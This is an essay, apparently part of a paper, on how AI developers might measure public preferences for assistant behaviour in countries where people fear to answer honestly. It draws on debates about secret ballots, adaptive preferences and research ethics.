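Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argues that many voters have two sets of preferences, one on private grounds and one on public grounds, and want to admit only to the second. Because a vote gives power over other people, he compares the voter to a juror, who must decide for the public. He thinks people vote out of greed, spite or class prejudice more readily in secret. He suggests that if men are voting on whether married women may own property, their wives and daughters are entitled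 to know how they voted.

Mill thought publicity was most valuable for people who disagreed with public opinion, because they would need solid reasons for their position. He did not want voters to obey public opinion.

Brennan and Pettit develop this into a practical proposal. Under their judgement ideal, a vote should express the voter's opinion of what is best for everyone. They suggest letting several people into the polling station at once, with one booth for candidate A and another for candidate B. Officials would not record who voted for whom, but friends and associates might see which booth a voter used. People want others to accept them, so a voter who expects questions will cast a vote they can defend to people with different interests.

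Voters might instead copy their friends, or invent a noble reason for a selfish choice. Brennan and Pettit reply that most people in a diverse society move between groups that disagree, so they can't easily please them all. They add that friends often see through hypocrisy. The reply is much weaker where everyone a person knows holds the same opinion, and Brennan and Pettit concede that social pressure may be undesirable in closed, homogeneous communities.

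They also accept secret voting as second best where nobody can stop intimidation, and give the Northern Ireland of their time as an example. Mill similarly considers secrecy the smaller evil where the powerful still control how people vote. He had once supported the secret ballot, and changed his mind because he thought landlords and employers in England had lost much of their power to coerce voters. So the best-known defenders of open voting give a developer no reason to accept answers that people in an authoritarian state give out of fear.

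Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, objects to forcing people to vote openly, even in free countries. Legislators must explain their votes because they have considerable power over others, but ordinary voters have very little, and are entitled to use it to protect themselves. Making voters defend their choices exposes them to shame and humiliation, a severe penalty for a mistake that probably harms nobody. It would also discourage timid or inarticulate people from voting, and favour those whose opinions are too conventional for anyone to challenge. Survey respondents usually have even less power than voters.

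Seglow replies to such worries in *Against the Secret Ballot* by arguing that knowing each other's electoral preferences is an integral part of democracy. Something similar may be true of rules for a chatbot that millions of people use, since those who have to live with a rule have a claim to hear the reasons for it. But they can hear the reasons without learning who gave them. OpenAI asked participants to explain their rankings in writing, and a developer could publish such explanations without names if the wording doesn't identify anyone.

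People may not need an audience to think about the public good. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Goodin argues that people "launder" their preferences when they decide as a group, expressing the public-spirited ones and holding back the selfish ones. In Thai villages, people voted on public works quite differently from how they had said they would, and they gave more weight to the community's needs as the discussion went on. American voters, who cast their ballots in secret, judge governments more by the national economy than by their own finances.

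If Goodin is right, people's answers depend heavily on which question they are asked. "What do you want from your own assistant?" and "What should assistants do for everyone in this country?" ask for the two sets of preferences that Mill described. Ordinary preference labels mix the two. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that picking one of two responses doesn't let people separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. A developer could ask both questions and keep both sets of answers private.

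Goodin would also let officials discount some preferences that people haven't laundered themselves, if the person's own wishes give grounds for it. Someone who is ashamed of being prejudiced, for example, has a preference about their preferences, and officials respect it by ignoring the prejudice. Goodin admits this is paternalistic, but he thinks it is less so because officials only disregard a demand and don't force anyone to do anything, and because citizens who aren't grateful afterwards can vote them out. The second reason doesn't apply to an AI company's survey, since respondents can't vote the company out.

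### What people would endorse on reflection

Even a public-spirited private answer may rest on a mistake. Some of the Chinese students described earlier supported the social credit system until researchers told them how it could be used for repression. Their first answers may have been honest, but it seems odd to call them the students' real values.

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones. Voorhoeve discusses a related proposal by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who measures people's welfare by how far they satisfy the preferences they would have for themselves if they were ideally rational. Some AI researchers go further with "coherent extrapolated volition", which Baum describes, in which an AI system would work out what people would value if they were as intelligent as the system.

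Nobody has given the reflective answer, so someone else has to supply it. Whoever chooses the facts, the arguments and when reflection stops can influence the result. A government could say that its critics would support it if they understood the danger of unrest, and a company could say that users would accept its rules if they understood the technology.

A developer can partly avoid this by letting people reflect for themselves, as in a deliberative poll. Voorhoeve's discussion also suggests that each person should be able to recognise the standard as covering what they want and giving it the importance they do, and that the standard shouldn't favour one reasonable idea of a good life over another. A developer who infers that people would change their minds could at least show them the inferred answer and ask whether they accept it. But people who are afraid would need to be able to reject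 it safely, so reflection doesn't remove the need for privacy.

### Preferences shaped before anyone asks

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this an adaptive preference, one that shifts to fit what a person can get. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that in Elster's account the shift happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The fox therefore differs from a Buddhist who deliberately gives up a desire.

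If satisfying preferences is all that matters, keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm, because the fox no longer wants them. Elster objects that if people's wants adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so their preferences could no longer help anyone choose between policies. He also objects that it seems wrong to count the fox's contentment as a success.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in India who had apparently not been angry about their condition until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. Preferences shaped by such low expectations are sincere. People who grew up with censorship may likewise see no reason for a chatbot to discuss politics, and would say so even in private. A list experiment would find no gap between their direct and private answers, because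 they aren't hiding anything.

Taken too far, this argument lets an outsider dismiss any opinion they dislike as the product of upbringing, because every preference has causes, including the preference for free speech. A researcher can instead look for evidence of adaptation in the particular case by giving people new information or more options and seeing whether their answers change. The women in Nussbaum's example changed their minds. But some people will keep their old opinion, and the researcher should then take seriously the possibility that it is their own.

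Nussbaum's reply relies less on what people say. She lists capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including health, political participation and protection of free speech, whether or not a majority asks for them. She still thinks people's informed desires provide some support for the list. Anyone who follows her must defend the list with moral arguments, because no survey can show that it is correct.

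### Two hidden majorities

Suppose 30% of people in one country say that an assistant should criticise their government when it deserves it, while a good list experiment puts private support at 55%. In another country, 30% say that an assistant should share their contempt for an ethnic minority, and private support is again 55%. The positions above lead to different decisions:

| What counts | People who hide criticism of the government | People who hide prejudice |
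|---|---|---|
| The private preference | The assistant criticises | The assistant shares the contempt |
| The answer people will defend in public | Mill and Brennan and Pettit would make an exception and use the secret answer | The assistant does not share the contempt |
| The answer people would give on reflection | The assistant criticises if the majority survives reflection | It depends on how many people would give up the prejudice |
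| Nussbaum's list of capabilities | Political speech has protection whatever the majority wants | The minority has protection whatever the majority wants |

Most readers will want an assistant that criticises the government but doesn't share the contempt. The survey figures are identical, so a rule based only on them can't produce such an assistant.

One rule could be to consider whom people fear. The critics fear officials who can imprison them, while the prejudiced fear their neighbours' disapproval, so Mill's exception for coercion would protect only the critics. But this rule gives the wrong result in a village where nearly everyone is prejudiced and the few tolerant people express contempt in public to avoid disapproval. It would count that contempt and ignore their private tolerance. It also fails if a government imprisons people for racist speech, because the rule would then protect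 the prejudiced.

Another approach is to ignore preferences about how other people fare, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences. This would exclude contempt for a minority, but also a wish that the minority be treated well. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, therefore considers whether to exclude altruistic as well as antisocial preferences. Many critics of a government want an assistant to criticise it partly for the sake of their fellow citizens, so the rule would also exclude part of their support for such criticism.

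Looking for a conflict among a prejudiced person's own wishes works if the person is ashamed of the prejudice, but many aren't. Goodin tries to extend the argument to sadists, reasoning that a sadist enjoys humiliating people because society treats them as having more dignity than a dog, and so has an unspoken interest in society continuing to respect that dignity. This ingenious argument doesn't cover someone who simply wants the minority to leave the country. Goodin concedes that malice held as a matter of principle would get through the self-laundering he describes.

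A better test is whether people could justify their wish to those it affects if nobody were allowed to punish them for it. Critics of the government can say that officials should answer for what they do, a reason even its supporters can understand. Supporters can reply that criticism leads to unrest. Both opinions pass the test, so people still have to settle that dispute themselves. The claim that a minority is worth less than the majority fails because the minority has no reason to accept it.

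The test assumes, though, that others owe members of the minority a justification, which the prejudiced majority denies. No rule can reliably separate the two cases without making some judgement about values. This one requires only the judgement that everyone has equal standing, which is much less than deciding which political opinions are correct. Harsanyi, whom Goodin quotes, gives a reason for it that even a utilitarian can accept. We care about satisfying other people's preferences out of sympathy for them, and sympathy can't require us to help them hurt someone else.

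A developer must also decide when to apply this judgement. Goodin contrasts input filters, which leave some preferences out of the count, with output filters such as legal rights, which allow every preference to be counted but rule out certain results. He prefers input filters because he thinks a state shows disrespect merely by counting degrading preferences.

Output filters seem better for an AI developer. Researchers can then question both groups under the same protection and record both figures, and the developer can say openly that the assistant will not express contempt for a minority, whatever the majority wants. If the developer instead deleted prejudiced answers before counting, outsiders could not tell whether it had also deleted answers that were merely inconvenient. Knowing that 55% share the prejudice is also useful, because preference labels from the same people may need checking.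 Publishing the figure is riskier, because in Kuran's theory people become bolder when they learn how many others agree with them.

### Who may correct a country's answers

Conitzer and colleagues discuss how people's psychology affects their feedback. They note that to correct for such effects, a developer needs a model in which something obscures people's "true" values. They ask whether those values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to get rid of unwelcome feedback.

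It is easier to find out what people would say without fear than what they would say without ignorance or propaganda. A private preference is what a person would say if they weren't afraid to answer. Researchers can approximate that condition for a random half of their respondents and measure how much their answers differ from the other half's. They can't run the same comparison with citizens who grew up without propaganda. A developer who claims to know what such citizens would want should disclose that the claim rests on a theory about them.

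Abuse is possible in both cases. Suppose 70% of respondents in a religious country say that an assistant should refuse to mock religion. A company that would rather sell one model everywhere could decide that these respondents are afraid of the clergy and lower the figure to 45%. Some may be afraid, but most may simply be devout. The same company might not think to check for fear when the answers suit it. Baum warns that designers often have several defensible methods and can pick the one that gives the result they wanted.

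Baum suggests three possible grounds for deliberately changing society's measured values: an existing collective decision process supports the change, the change improves how people's values are counted, or an independent ethical theory justifies it. The first ground helps little under an unelected government, because its claim to speak for the nation is also in doubt. Correcting answers for the effect of fear could meet the second, if there is good evidence that fear changed them.

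No single group is well placed to judge that evidence. People may be afraid of the government, and the company has a product to sell. Exiles know the country and can speak freely, but many left because they opposed the government. Brennan and Pettit propose an independent tribunal to decide when and where intimidation makes secret voting necessary. An AI developer could set up a similar panel that includes researchers from the country and people who disagree about its politics. The panel would choose the questions and the correction method before anyone sees the answers.

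The panel should also decide in advance how much evidence a correction needs. Suppose 70% of respondents endorse a view when asked directly and a list experiment puts the figure at 55%, but the two methods also differ by 10 points on a harmless placebo question. Fear could then explain only 5 of the 15 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the panel should keep the 70% figure for now. The same standard must apply when a correction would move the result away from what the company wants.

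A developer could report both the share of respondents who endorse a value openly and the share who endorse it privately, and explain which one it used and why. People who disagree with the choice could then use both figures to argue against it. *Open-Secret Voting* (Vermeule, 2015) similarly proposes that a group vote both openly and secretly, so that one vote provides a second opinion on the other.

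### What researchers owe respondents

These methods ask people to take a risk mainly for someone else's benefit. If the police find out who took part in a survey about criticising the government, they may question respondents whatever they answered, and local interviewers may be in even more danger. Researchers should therefore first ask whether they need the dangerous question. They could learn a good deal about trust in chatbots by asking whether an assistant should admit when it doesn't know something, which is unlikely to interest the police.

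Respondents can consent only to risks they understand, so they need to know who is paying for the survey, who will hold the answers, which governments could demand them and what the developer will do with the results. A signed form would create the record they fear, so anonymous spoken consent is often safer. Researchers may get fewer answers if they warn people honestly, as happened with the reminder of surveillance in Karpa's experiment, but someone who answers without a warning and would have refused with one has not consented to the risk.

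People also need to know what researchers can learn about their group. Suppose 30% of a country privately opposes the government, but a list experiment finds that 80% of one minority does. Officials would then have more reason to suspect every member of that minority, including those who never took part or consented. Flipping answers on people's phones doesn't prevent this, because it hides individual answers but preserves the group's average. Researchers may have to publish only national figures, or show the details only to the independent panel.

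Leaving people out of a survey because answering would be dangerous keeps them safe, but it also does harm. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for American research on people, covers both who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. If developers avoid every dangerous country, people in freer countries will write the rules for assistants that people in the dangerous ones may also use. A government could then keep its critics out of the data by making it dangerous to survey them. Baum makes a related point about the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, whose values would carry far more weight in any count today if so many of them had not been killed. Developers who count only the living accept that result without comment.

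Developers can at least avoid assuming that people they can't survey share the views of those they can. Suppose researchers can safely reach 60% of a country's adults, and half of those, or 30% of all adults, want an assistant to help users criticise officials. The 40% they can't reach might all agree or all disagree, so true support could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Developers could use interviews with emigrants as a hint of where in that range support lies, as long as they label the answers as emigrants' opinions.

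With a range that wide, the developer may do better to leave the choice to each user. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request. An assistant could avoid volunteering criticism of the government but help anyone who asks for it. A request for such help is also a record of what someone privately thinks, so users would face the same danger as survey respondents. The developer would have to protect these requests as carefully as survey answers.
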